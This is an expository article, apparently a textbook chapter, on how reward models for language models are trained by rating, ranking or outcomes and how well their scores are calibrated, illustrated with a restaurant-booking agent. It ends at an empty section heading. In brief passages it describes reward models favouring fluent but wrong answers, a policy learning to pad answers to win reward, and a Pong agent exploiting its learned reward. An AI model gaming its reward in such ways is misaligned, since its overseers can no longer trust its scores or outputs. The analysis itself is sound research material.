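# Rating or ranking: how language models learn to evaluate actions, and what it costs in calibration

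## Ratings, rankings, outcomes and calibration: the basic ideas

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Developers shape its behaviour largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer or takes a step, a procedure gives the result a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A short program can score a sum with a known answer, but no such program exists for a letter of condolence or a travel plan, so developers train another model to score those. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, Lambert describes such models as proxies for what people want.

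An *evaluator* is any model that judges actions. A *reward model* is an evaluator whose output is used as the reward in training or to choose among answers. A *language-model judge* is an evaluator that answers a question about a response, with or without written reasoning.

An evaluator can learn to grade each action by itself (*rating*), to tell which of several actions is better (*ranking*), or to predict what an action will lead to. The choice hardly matters for many purposes, but it does matter when someone uses the score as a forecast to decide whether to act.

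### An agent at work

Suppose somebody asks an agent to book a table for four at a restaurant on Friday. The *state* is all the information the agent has: the request, the pages it has opened and the replies so far. For a plain chatbot, the state is just the prompt. The *action* is what the agent does next, such as filling in the booking form or sending an email. The *outcome* is what follows, which in this case is whether there is a table on Friday. The *policy* is the model that chooses the action, usually the one being trained, and *on-policy* data are samples of the policy's own current behaviour.

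An evaluator takes a state s and an action a and returns a number, r(s, a). That number can reflect both how good the action is compared with the alternatives and how promising the state is. For example, if the goal is to get a table at a restaurant, almost any sensible action looks good when tables are free, but even the best available action is unlikely to work when the restaurant is full.

### Three training targets

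People can grade each action, say from 0 for useless to 4 for excellent. Training then minimises the squared error between the score and the grade h:

(r(s, a) − h)²

This is smallest on average when the score equals the mean grade people give to that kind of action in that kind of state. The evaluator therefore adopts the graders' scale. If graders are stricter about tax questions than about poems, the evaluator will be too.

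Grading consistently is hard, and comparing is often easier and more reliable, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, gives as the advantage of pairwise data. The usual loss for comparisons comes from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which, up to a change of units, also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. Each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that action a₁ beats action a₂ is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

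P(a₁ beats a₂) = σ(r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1: σ(0) is 0.50, σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(2) is 0.88. If a₁ is the action people preferred, the loss on that pair is

−log σ(r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₂))

The loss is 0.69 when the two actions score the same, 0.31 when the preferred action scores 1 higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. Training adjusts the gaps between scores until they match how often people prefer one action to the other. The Plackett–Luce model does the same for rankings of more than two actions.

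Sometimes nobody has to judge, because the world supplies the label. The code passes its tests or fails them; the table is there on Friday or it is not. Write y = 1 for success and y = 0 for failure, and let q = σ(r(s, a)) be the predicted probability of success. The cross-entropy loss is

−[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the action succeeds and 2.30 if it fails. The average loss is lowest when q equals the true frequency of success. The logistic function here takes a single score, whereas in the Bradley–Terry loss it takes the difference between two. So although the formulas look alike, putting a ranking-trained score through the logistic function does not generally give the probability of success.

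Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out all three losses in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, and note that the Bradley–Terry loss constrains only differences between rewards. This limit comes from the loss, not from the source of the labels. Lambert points out that training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to a mathematics problem still produces a Bradley–Terry model, although every label began as an observed outcome.

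A rating also need not be a probability. If the graders were consistent, a score of 3.1 on a five-step helpfulness scale can be compared across prompts, but it does not by itself give a chance of success.

### What comparisons leave open

Take any evaluator r and add to its scores an amount c(s) that depends on the state and not on the action:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s)

For two actions in the same state,

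r′(s, a₁) − r′(s, a₂) = r(s, a₁) + c(s) − r(s, a₂) − c(s) = r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₂)

The added amount c(s) cancels in this difference. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference, so it is the same for r and r′. Even if c(s) were +5 for every poem request and −40 for every tax question, no number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt would reveal it.

The squared-error loss does depend on c(s). Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show in *Poolwise* that the squared error, averaged over the answers to one prompt, includes the square of the sum of c(s) and the evaluator's existing average error on that prompt. Moving the average score away from the prompt's average rating therefore increases the loss, and training pulls the scores back. Cross-entropy has the same effect, since adding c(s) to a single score changes the predicted probability.

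Statisticians have long known about the free constant. The standard remedy, given in the review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), is to impose a constraint, for instance that all the scores sum to zero. The scores are then unique as long as the comparisons connect all the items. This works well in a chess league, where two players who have never met have opponents in common, or opponents of opponents. Answers to different prompts usually have no such link, because people compare answers to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025), which studies how to learn the strength of a preference, concludes that comparisons are meaningful only between items, or features of items, connected by similar training comparisons.

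The main reason this has not bothered people more is that it does not affect the most common use of a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy in the usual training problem, where the policy is trained to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Someone who only wants to train a better chatbot can therefore ignore c(s).

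### Learning a score and selecting by it

Rating and ranking are ways of learning a score. *Reward-based selection* then uses that score to choose an action or reinforce it. Learning a score and using it are easy to confuse, because sorting answers by score produces a ranking whether the evaluator learned from grades or from comparisons. Either kind of evaluator can pick the best of ten answers.

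Some kinds of selection need only the order of the actions within a state. For example, *best-of-N* samples N answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A state-only shift c(s) moves all N scores equally, so the winner stays the same. (Separately, picking the top score favours actions whose scores are too high by accident.) The shift also doesn't affect a comparison of two policies on the same prompts with the same evaluator, because it moves both policies' scores equally. *GRPO*, a reinforcement learning method, scores a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. It uses the gaps between scores as well as their order, but subtracting the average removes c(s).

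Other uses need scores that mean the same thing in different states:

- accepting every answer above one fixed threshold
- abstaining when no available action is good enough
- comparing answers to different prompts, for example to keep the best 30 per cent of a training set
- deciding when to hand the matter to a human

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of an automated diagnosis system, which should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low. For language models, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *WILDREWARD* that a developer who wants one cut-off for unacceptable answers, whatever the question, needs scores that are comparable across questions.

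These uses require different information from the scores. Keeping the best 30 per cent of a mixed pool requires only a common order across prompts, since applying the same increasing function to every score leaves the kept set unchanged. Weighing losses against gains requires actual probabilities. If a failed action loses twice what a success gains, the agent should act when its chance of success exceeds two thirds, and it cannot determine whether that is so from a score of 7.4 alone.

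Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much damage the free constant does in practice, using six reward models, three trained on preference pairs and three on ratings. The models scored answers from HelpSteer, a collection that people had graded for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each model, they pooled four answers to each of 378 prompts and kept the top-scoring 30 per cent. The kept answers had a mean helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. They then subtracted from every score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt, which preserves the order within each prompt, and selected again. The mean helpfulness of the kept answers fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points.

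The experiment confirms that a state-only shift can spoil selection across prompts while leaving every local ranking intact. It also shows that the level of a ranking-trained score need not be random, even though the training objective doesn't determine it. The two largest losses, 0.33 and 0.26, came from models trained on pairs, so their original scores must have carried useful information about which prompts had good answers. Presumably this is because one network scores every prompt, and what it learns about quality on one carries over to others.

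Even so, a threshold chosen on one collection of answers can keep a very different share of another. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30 per cent of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 per cent in the other half, but 46 to 60 per cent in the related collection HelpSteer2. The answers in HelpSteer2 come from different sources, and some of the increase may reflect better answers, but a developer could not tell how much from the scores alone.

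### Calibration and its measures

An evaluator is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often actions succeed. For example, about 70 per cent of the actions it gives a probability of 0.7 should succeed. In symbols, P(y = 1 | q = p) = p for every p, where q is the stated probability and y = 1 means the action succeeds.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Guo and colleagues compute it by sorting n predictions into bins of equal width, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the share of successes there:

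ECE = Σ (number in bin / n) × |share of successes − average prediction|

Zero is perfect. The *Brier score* works on single predictions and is the average of (q − y)², so it is the squared-error loss with an observed outcome in place of a grade. If the true chance of success is p, the expected Brier score of a prediction q is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term comes from chance, so no forecaster can remove it. The first term is zero only when q = p. A scoring rule is *proper* if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The Brier score and cross-entropy are both proper.

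Training on a proper scoring rule does not guarantee calibration, however. The image and text classifiers that Guo and colleagues examined were trained on cross-entropy, and the modern ones were badly overconfident. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further by making its predictions more confident. In one run, test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the network was overfitting the cross-entropy, so it picked the right class more often even as its probabilities became less accurate.

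A common repair is *Platt scaling*, which maps a raw score z to a probability with two fitted numbers:

q = σ(az + b)

Fitting a and b uses labelled examples that the network has not trained on, and it leaves the network unchanged. The number a scales the scores and b shifts them, so the order stays the same as long as a is positive.

What ECE measures depends on the labels. Peng and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the difference between two answers' scores and reached an ECE of 2.76 per cent, against 8.81 per cent for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. Both figures measure the calibration of the evaluator's probability that it has picked the better of two answers. Any shift that depends only on the state cancels in the difference, so an evaluator can have a low ECE even if it cannot tell whether either answer is good.

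For scores of single actions, Platt scaling has to correct the shift with the same b in every state. It can't do this if the shift varies from state to state.

Low ECE is weak evidence even when the labels are the right ones. Consider a forecaster who finds out that 55 per cent of actions succeed overall and then predicts 0.55 every time. Of the actions given 0.55, 55 per cent succeed. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has said nothing about any particular action. What is missing is *sharpness*, the degree to which predictions separate likely successes from likely failures. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives the relation for the expected Brier score:

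Brier score = variance of the outcome − sharpness + miscalibration

ECE measures a version of the final term only.

On a finite sample, ECE can favour an uninformative forecast over the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Always answering 0.5 gives an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while reporting every true probability exactly gives an ECE of at least 1/3. The exact predictions are all different, so each forms its own group, where the observed frequency is either 0 or 1 and therefore at least 1/3 from the prediction. Sorting predictions into wide bins reduces the problem, but the paper shows that the constant forecast never does worse than the exact one on the existing measures it examines.

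The Brier score does not reward this trick, but a model can reach a low Brier score through high accuracy and still be poorly calibrated, as *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes. It therefore makes sense to report both measures.

### Two states, four actions

In the restaurant example, the agent can face two states. In state 1, the website shows free tables. Filling in the booking form (action A) succeeds with probability 0.90, and sending an email (action B) succeeds with probability 0.80. In state 2, the restaurant is full. Joining the waiting list (action C) succeeds with probability 0.30, and phoning in the hope of a cancellation (action D) succeeds with probability 0.20. We assume that all four actions appear equally often in the test data.

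A ranking-trained scorer gives 2 to the better action and 1 to the worse one in both states. A rating-trained scorer gives 0.85, 0.86, 0.28 and 0.22. The table compares them with two other forecasts. Each distinct prediction has its own ECE bin, and there is enough data that chance doesn't affect the results.

| Forecast | A | B | C | D | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.155 |
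| Rating-trained | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.038 | 0.157 |
| Ranking-trained, through the logistic function | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.256 | 0.311 |
| Ranking-trained, after Platt scaling | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Always the base rate | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.248 |

If the agent has to act every time, it does better with the ranking-trained scorer, which gives the best action in each state, A and C, the highest score. The agent then succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The rating-trained scorer puts B slightly above A, and the agent succeeds 55 per cent of the time. Its *regret*, the true value lost by taking the action the evaluator scores highest instead of the best action, is 0.10 in state 1 and zero in state 2. This mistake has little effect on ECE. With ordinary bins of width 0.1, A and B share a bin, their errors almost cancel, and the rating-trained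 scorer's ECE drops to 0.0025.

Suppose the agent acts only when its top prediction is above 0.5 and otherwise asks the user. This is the right rule if a success scores +1, a failure −1 and asking 0. The ranking-trained scorer's top prediction is 0.88 in both states, so the agent acts in both. In state 2 it joins the waiting list, which fails seven times in ten. With the rating-trained scorer, the agent sends the email in state 1 but asks the user in state 2, where the top prediction is 0.28. The ranking-trained scorer averages 0.8 in state 1 and −0.4 in state 2, for a total of 0.4. The rating-trained scorer averages 0.6 and 0, for a total of 0.6. Using the ranking to choose the action and the rating to decide whether to take it would give a total of 0.8.

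Platt scaling brings the ranking-trained scorer's ECE from 0.256 to zero but changes none of these decisions. A and C have the same raw score, so any function of that score must give them the same probability. The fitted value is 0.60, the average of 0.90 and 0.30, and the agent still acts in state 2. The problem shows up in the rescaled scorer's Brier score, which at 0.245 is hardly better than that of the constant guess.

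A different correction, adding 0.3 to both scores in state 1 and subtracting 2.6 from both in state 2, would work. The logistic function would then return 0.91, 0.79, 0.35 and 0.17, and the agent would fill in the form when there are tables and ask the user when there are none. But the correction leaves the gap between the two scores at 1 in each state, so it doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. The amounts to add and subtract therefore have to come from ratings or observed outcomes.

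## Pairwise human preferences: what a ranking-trained reward model knows

The reward model in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a real counterpart of the ranking-trained scorer in the restaurant example. Developers first turned raw language models into chat assistants using RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns from their choices, and developers use its scores to train the policy.

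### From a choice to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected pairwise preferences. Crowdworkers asked a language model of 52 billion parameters for help with anything they wanted. At each turn they saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The first round of collection produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences. They weighted the rest equally, so the training data did not distinguish "somewhat better" from "far better".

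The reward model is usually a language model modified with a small linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives this as the standard design. During training, the network scores the two answers of a pair separately, and the Bradley–Terry loss adjusts the gap between the scores. After training, the network can score a single answer on its own.

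A reward model has to generalize a good deal to score a new answer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 for each chatbot. An answer in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons, whereas estimating N separate strengths takes at least on the order of N log N. The method works only because the network gives similar scores to similar answers. A new answer has no record of wins and losses, so the model predicts its score from its resemblance to answers in the training data.

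### Why people compare

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this method to deep reinforcement learning, starting with Atari games and simulated robots. People watched two one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and said which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. People can compare clips without agreeing on what "7 out of 10" means. The researchers found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks, though they report this from experience and give no figures.

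They did test a related question, whether comparisons still help when exact numbers are available. They replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward. In one version, the program reported only which clip had earned more. In the other, it reported each clip's total reward, and the reward model learned to predict these totals using squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that regression was difficult. On Atari, the researchers had clipped the rewards, so the model in effect predicted only their sign. The two methods performed quite differently on individual games, but neither was consistently better.

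This result shows that comparisons can be the better training target even when numerical scores are available, and that the advantage can disappear once the scale is controlled. It doesn't test human consistency, because the program never contradicted itself.

In the 2017 work, the clips in a pair generally began from different states, so a shift in the scores that varies with the state changes the loss. The comparisons leave only a constant common to all states undetermined, which the researchers removed by normalising the rewards to a mean of zero. When people compare two chatbot answers to the same prompt, the comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for every prompt.

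Human comparisons are also far from consistent. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent expected by chance. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, found agreement of about 67 per cent among labellers they had hired and trained on a money scale. If two people each independently had a 75 per cent chance of picking a particular option in a pair, they would agree 62.5 per cent of the time.

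Christiano and colleagues built some human error into their model. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which turns the predicted preference for a score gap d into

P = 0.9 σ(d) + 0.05

The prediction never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap. The plain Bradley–Terry model has no such ceiling, so a careless click on an obvious pair counts as strong evidence that the pair was not obvious.

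### Two kinds of calibration

A reward model can be calibrated in two senses. It has *preference calibration* if people choose one answer over another about as often as it predicts, so an answer given an 80 per cent chance of beating its rival is chosen in about 80 per cent of such cases. It has *quality calibration* if answers with the same score are equally good on average, or succeed equally often, whatever the prompt. Preference calibration does not guarantee quality calibration, because the gap between two scores can be the same whether both answers are good or both are bad.

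Bai and colleagues tested preference calibration by grouping held-out pairs by score gap and checking how often people had chosen the higher-scoring reply. A reward model trained only on helpfulness followed the logistic curve very closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, as people chose the higher-scoring reply somewhat more often than it predicted.

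If training raises a policy's scores by a known amount over a reference model's, the developer can therefore predict how often people will prefer the new policy. Bai and colleagues restrict this claim to people like their crowdworkers and to scores within the tested range, and they saw serious failures when reinforcement learning pushed scores much higher. Even among ordinary replies, the reward model was less accurate when both replies in a pair had high scores. Bai and colleagues give several possible reasons: good replies may be harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and their scores lie close together.

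The reward model predicts which reply a crowdworker would choose. The researchers told the workers not to reward lying but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work. In one test, about how American presidential elections work, the reward models scored a fluent explanation containing subtle errors far above an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers had written the flawed explanation by hand, so it was unlike the training data. But if most people would choose that explanation, a reward model could give it a high probability of winning and still be perfectly calibrated.

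*RewardUQ* (2026), a more recent study from ETH Zurich, compares four ways of attaching uncertainty to a reward model, using networks of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. On RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, the expected calibration error of the predicted preferences was typically below 0.10. The smaller models made many predictions near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from it. The study attributes the diminishing gains from larger models to greater overconfidence. Model size and starting point mattered most. Methods that keep the network fixed and train only a small addition did clearly better when the network had already been trained as a reward model.

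These errors are low partly because the researchers discarded any training settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data before choosing among the rest. They also entered every test pair twice, once in each order, which is sensible because the order is arbitrary. But this means the first answer wins exactly half the time, so a model that always answered 0.5 would have an ECE of zero. The smaller models can therefore get a low ECE easily, since their predictions cluster near 0.5. To guard against this, *RewardUQ* also scores how often the models are confidently right and confidently wrong. It does not test whether any of the models train a better policy.

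*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) examines released reward models on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect and varied by prompt category. Leaderboard accuracy is therefore a rough guide even to preference calibration.

The free constant also makes uncertainty harder to estimate. A common method trains several scorers and measures doubt by the spread of their scores for an answer. But the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't set a common level for the scores, so two scorers could agree on every comparison and still give the same answer 3 and 40. The spread would then look like great doubt. *RewardUQ* avoids this for its ensembles with a penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. This makes the scorers comparable, but it fixes the level by convention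 and adds no information about whether the answers are good.

### Why one Platt fit may fail

A developer who still wants quality calibration can ask experts to mark a few hundred answers as acceptable or not, then fit Platt scaling to the reward model's scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, argues that this leaves reward-model calibration unsolved. The labels are expensive because they require the absolute judgments that comparisons were supposed to avoid. The same score may mean different things for a coding question and a piece of creative writing. Scores also drift as the policy improves during training, so the fitted mapping goes out of date.

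Roitman offers no measurements, but the restaurant example already showed that a single fit fails when scores shift from state to state. It is less clear what should replace it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried a correction that depends on the prompt. They estimated each prompt's average score from separately generated answers, then fitted one coefficient to that average and another to an answer's distance from it. On held-out prompts, this changed the mean helpfulness of the selected answers by between −0.011 and +0.018 points on a 0-to-4 scale, no clear improvement over the raw scores. Several other corrections, including a logistic one, did no better. A prompt's average score presumably mixes real quality with an arbitrary level, and the average alone cannot separate them. However, the experiment measured selection, and a correction could still improve the probabilities without changing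 which answers are selected.

Drift can make a fit inaccurate even on a single prompt. Suppose that sound answers and confident, padded, wrong ones both tend to score 2. In the calibration data, 90 per cent of the answers scoring 2 are sound, so the fit maps 2 to 0.9. Reinforcement learning then teaches the policy to pad. The reward model is unchanged and the fit still maps 2 to 0.9, but now only 60 per cent of the policy's answers scoring 2 are sound.

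*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model unable to represent human preferences exactly will learn the best approximation for the answers in its training data. As the policy moves away from those answers, a different approximation becomes best, so even unlimited comparisons of the original kind do not guarantee the best policy. Christiano and colleagues had already seen an extreme case in the game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless repetitive rallies.

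Evidence also suggests that calibration depends on whose answers the evaluator judges. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studies process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will succeed. The models consistently overestimated this chance, more so for weaker policies, which are more likely to fail after a good start. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), however, a mapping fitted once to other models' answers stayed accurate on a policy that was changing through training. Both studies concern the chance of a correct answer, which can be checked against an answer key. With human preferences, a developer would have to keep collecting new judgments to check whether the evaluator stays calibrated as the policy changes.

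### The case for order alone

Up to this point the missing scale has looked like a defect. Sun and colleagues argue that for choosing answers it is none. People use neural classifiers for their accuracy, although the probabilities are often overconfident, and a reward model likewise needs only to put answers in the right order. They call this property *order consistency*. Write r for the true quality and r̂ for the learned score. Then for any two distinct combinations of prompt and answer,

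(r̂(s₁, a₁) − r̂(s₂, a₂)) × (r(s₁, a₁) − r(s₂, a₂)) > 0

The two differences must have the same sign. This holds whenever r̂ is a strictly increasing function of r, so the learned score can space actions differently from the true score as long as it ranks them in the same order.

The two prompts in this definition may differ, so the definition is stricter than best-of-N requires. It also can't be fully enforced by Bradley–Terry training on same-prompt pairs, which leaves c(s) free.

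The Bradley–Terry model is optional if only the order of the answers matters. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each pair, labeling the winning answer 1 and the losing answer 0, and training an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and one answer. The classifier's output before the logistic function serves as the score.

The classifier estimates an answer's chance of beating another answer to the same prompt, so it helps no more than Bradley–Terry in deciding whether either answer is good enough. Its loss does constrain the level of the scores, as in rating. But with same-prompt pairs, half the labels for every prompt are 1, even if all the answers are dreadful, so the loss pulls the average prediction for each prompt towards 0.5.

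Sun and colleagues prove that a model will recover the true order of most pairs if it agrees closely enough with the labels and the labellers are accurate enough. With both of the bound's error parameters set to 0.05, the model has to agree with 99.75 per cent of the labels, and the labellers have to be right at least 97 per cent of the time on nearly every pair. The bound then guarantees the correct order for just under 75 per cent of pairs. Human labels are far less accurate than this, so the case for the classifier rests on experiments.

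The researchers did more than 12,000 runs. Six language models, three from the Gemma and Llama families and a fine-tuned version of each, answered prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Existing reward models stood in for human labellers, and their scores were treated as the truth. These simulated labellers chose the better of two answers with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference between the answers' true scores, so they erred more often on close pairs. Different values of β gave error rates from 5 to 38 per cent. Each trained evaluator then picked the answer it scored highest from 500 answers to each test prompt.

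The classifiers generally picked better answers. Bradley–Terry models were ahead when fewer than about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, but they deteriorated faster as errors became more common. At a fixed noise setting, the classifiers also led at every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The result is strong in one respect, since the simulated labellers made errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If human disagreement of the size reported above reflects a similar rate of error, real preference data fall in the range where classifiers did better. But real errors may be harder to deal with, because people share habits, such as liking a polished answer, and shared errors do not average out.

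The researchers also had the simulated labellers compare answers to different prompts. This produced better evaluators than same-prompt comparisons did, especially when the two answers to a prompt were similar. Cross-prompt comparisons could also, in principle, put the scores for different prompts on a common scale. A reward model can compare any two scores it has produced, but a person may not be able to say whether a sonnet is better than an explanation of a tax form. The experiments did not test this, because they involved no human labellers.

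### When the size of an improvement matters

Best-of-N treats each prompt separately, but a trained policy uses the same network for every prompt, so a change that improves some answers can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to preference pairs. The average loss fell, but for 27 per cent of the examples it ended higher than it began. Training involved trade-offs between examples, and the comparisons contained no information about which trade-offs to make.

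Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only which of two answers won can return the developer's most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of attainable models. The proof needs only two prompts, such as one asking for a child's dose of a medicine and one asking for a birthday verse. In this example, only two models are attainable. Model 1 gives the better dose, and model 2 writes the better verse. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about how much each improvement matters.

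| Developer | Value of the better dose | Value of the better verse | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical service | 100 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Greeting-card company | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

Both developers would supply the same comparisons, preferring model 1 on the dose and model 2 on the verse. An algorithm given the same data must return the same model to both, so one developer gets the wrong model. More comparisons of these answers would not help. The problem would disappear if a third model could be trained to do both tasks well, so the theorem matters only where a policy cannot improve everywhere at once.

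A defender of Bradley–Terry can reply that the model recovers the size of the gap between two answers from how often people choose each one. This requires noise in people's choices, whereas the theorem treats the developer's preference as fixed and noiseless. If people's errors followed the logistic curve with the same scale on every prompt, comparisons would contain the missing information.

Whitfill and Slocum doubt that choice frequencies show how much better one answer is than another. Nearly everyone prefers a correct dose to a dangerous one, and a sentence without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it. If 95 per cent choose the better answer in both cases, the Bradley–Terry gap is 2.9 in both. Frequency measures how easy a difference is to see, not how much it matters. Most pairs also have only one label, so their choice frequency can't be observed directly.

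Large reward gaps are hard to estimate. A gap of 5 predicts agreement of 99.3 per cent and a gap of 7 predicts 99.9, so a small error in the measured rate of agreement produces a large error in the estimated gap. Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own theory and recommend comparing answers of fairly similar quality.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers directly how much they prefer one answer to another. Their labellers chose the better of two answers, then stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five labellers made more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data. The labellers reported that naming an amount made each judgment only 6 to 10 per cent slower. The payments were hypothetical, and some judgments used a reference improvement worth 1 as the unit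 instead of money. The researchers divided each labeller's values by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale.

The answers have some face validity. One labeller gave a high value, 6.34, to replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures, while a slightly more formal definition of the nuclear family received 0.13. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley–Terry on the grounds that the values do not follow the logistic distribution. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the Bradley–Terry model describes how judgments of one pair vary and doesn't specify how the gaps are distributed over thousands of different pairs.

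To use the sums in training, they changed DPO to fit the gap between two answers' implied rewards to the stated value by squared error, and called this cardinal DPO. In their first experiment, two simple models differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could say which model was better overall. Cardinal DPO favoured the labeller's choice in 90.27 per cent of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.29 per cent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, cardinal DPO was right 91.67 per cent of the time and DPO 33.33 per cent. The researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so the true difference is probably smaller.

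A second experiment took exact values from a reward model, and cardinal DPO reached a mean reward 50 per cent higher. This confirms that preference sizes help when they are accurate. The third experiment is closer to practice because it used the human judgments and a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Measure (per cent) | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1 | 51.6 |
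| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) | 33.3 | 33.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| AGIEval (human examinations) | 30.5 | 30.6 |

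The pattern fits the theory. Cardinal DPO gets hardly any more pairs right than DPO, but it does better on the ones people value and worse on style. Scores on the objective tests are nearly equal, as expected if the sums change the model's priorities without teaching it new facts. But the evidence is thin, because these figures have no error margins and both models lose almost every Arena-Hard contest. The advantage also depends on how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point. With a weaker constraint, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred answer 65 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for DPO. With a stronger one, the figure was 34 per cent for both.

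### Order, size and level

The two arguments mostly concern different uses of a score. Sun and colleagues assume that someone will generate several answers and keep the best, which requires only the order of the scores. Whitfill and Slocum assume that one policy of limited ability must serve many prompts, so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter too. A developer could accept both arguments, using a classifier for best-of-N selection and collecting stated values for training.

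They don't conflict, because order consistency isn't enough for every kind of optimization. Suppose policy A gives answers worth 0 and 10 equally often, while policy B always gives answers worth 6. B is better on average, by 6 to 5. Squaring every score preserves the order of the answers, but now A averages 50 and B 36. RLHF maximises average reward, so an evaluator that ranks every answer correctly can still train the wrong policy. Sun and colleagues make their claim for sampling-based methods and for problems of choosing a single action, and they test it only on best-of-500.

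Stated values do not calibrate the reward to absolute quality either. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a developer's preferences over models determine the reward only up to a common positive factor and an arbitrary constant for each prompt, the same c(s) that comparisons leave undetermined. A labeller might pay $5 to replace a disastrous answer with a bad one and $5 to replace a good answer with an excellent one, and the training data would record 5 in both cases.

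## Agents that predict what an action will lead to

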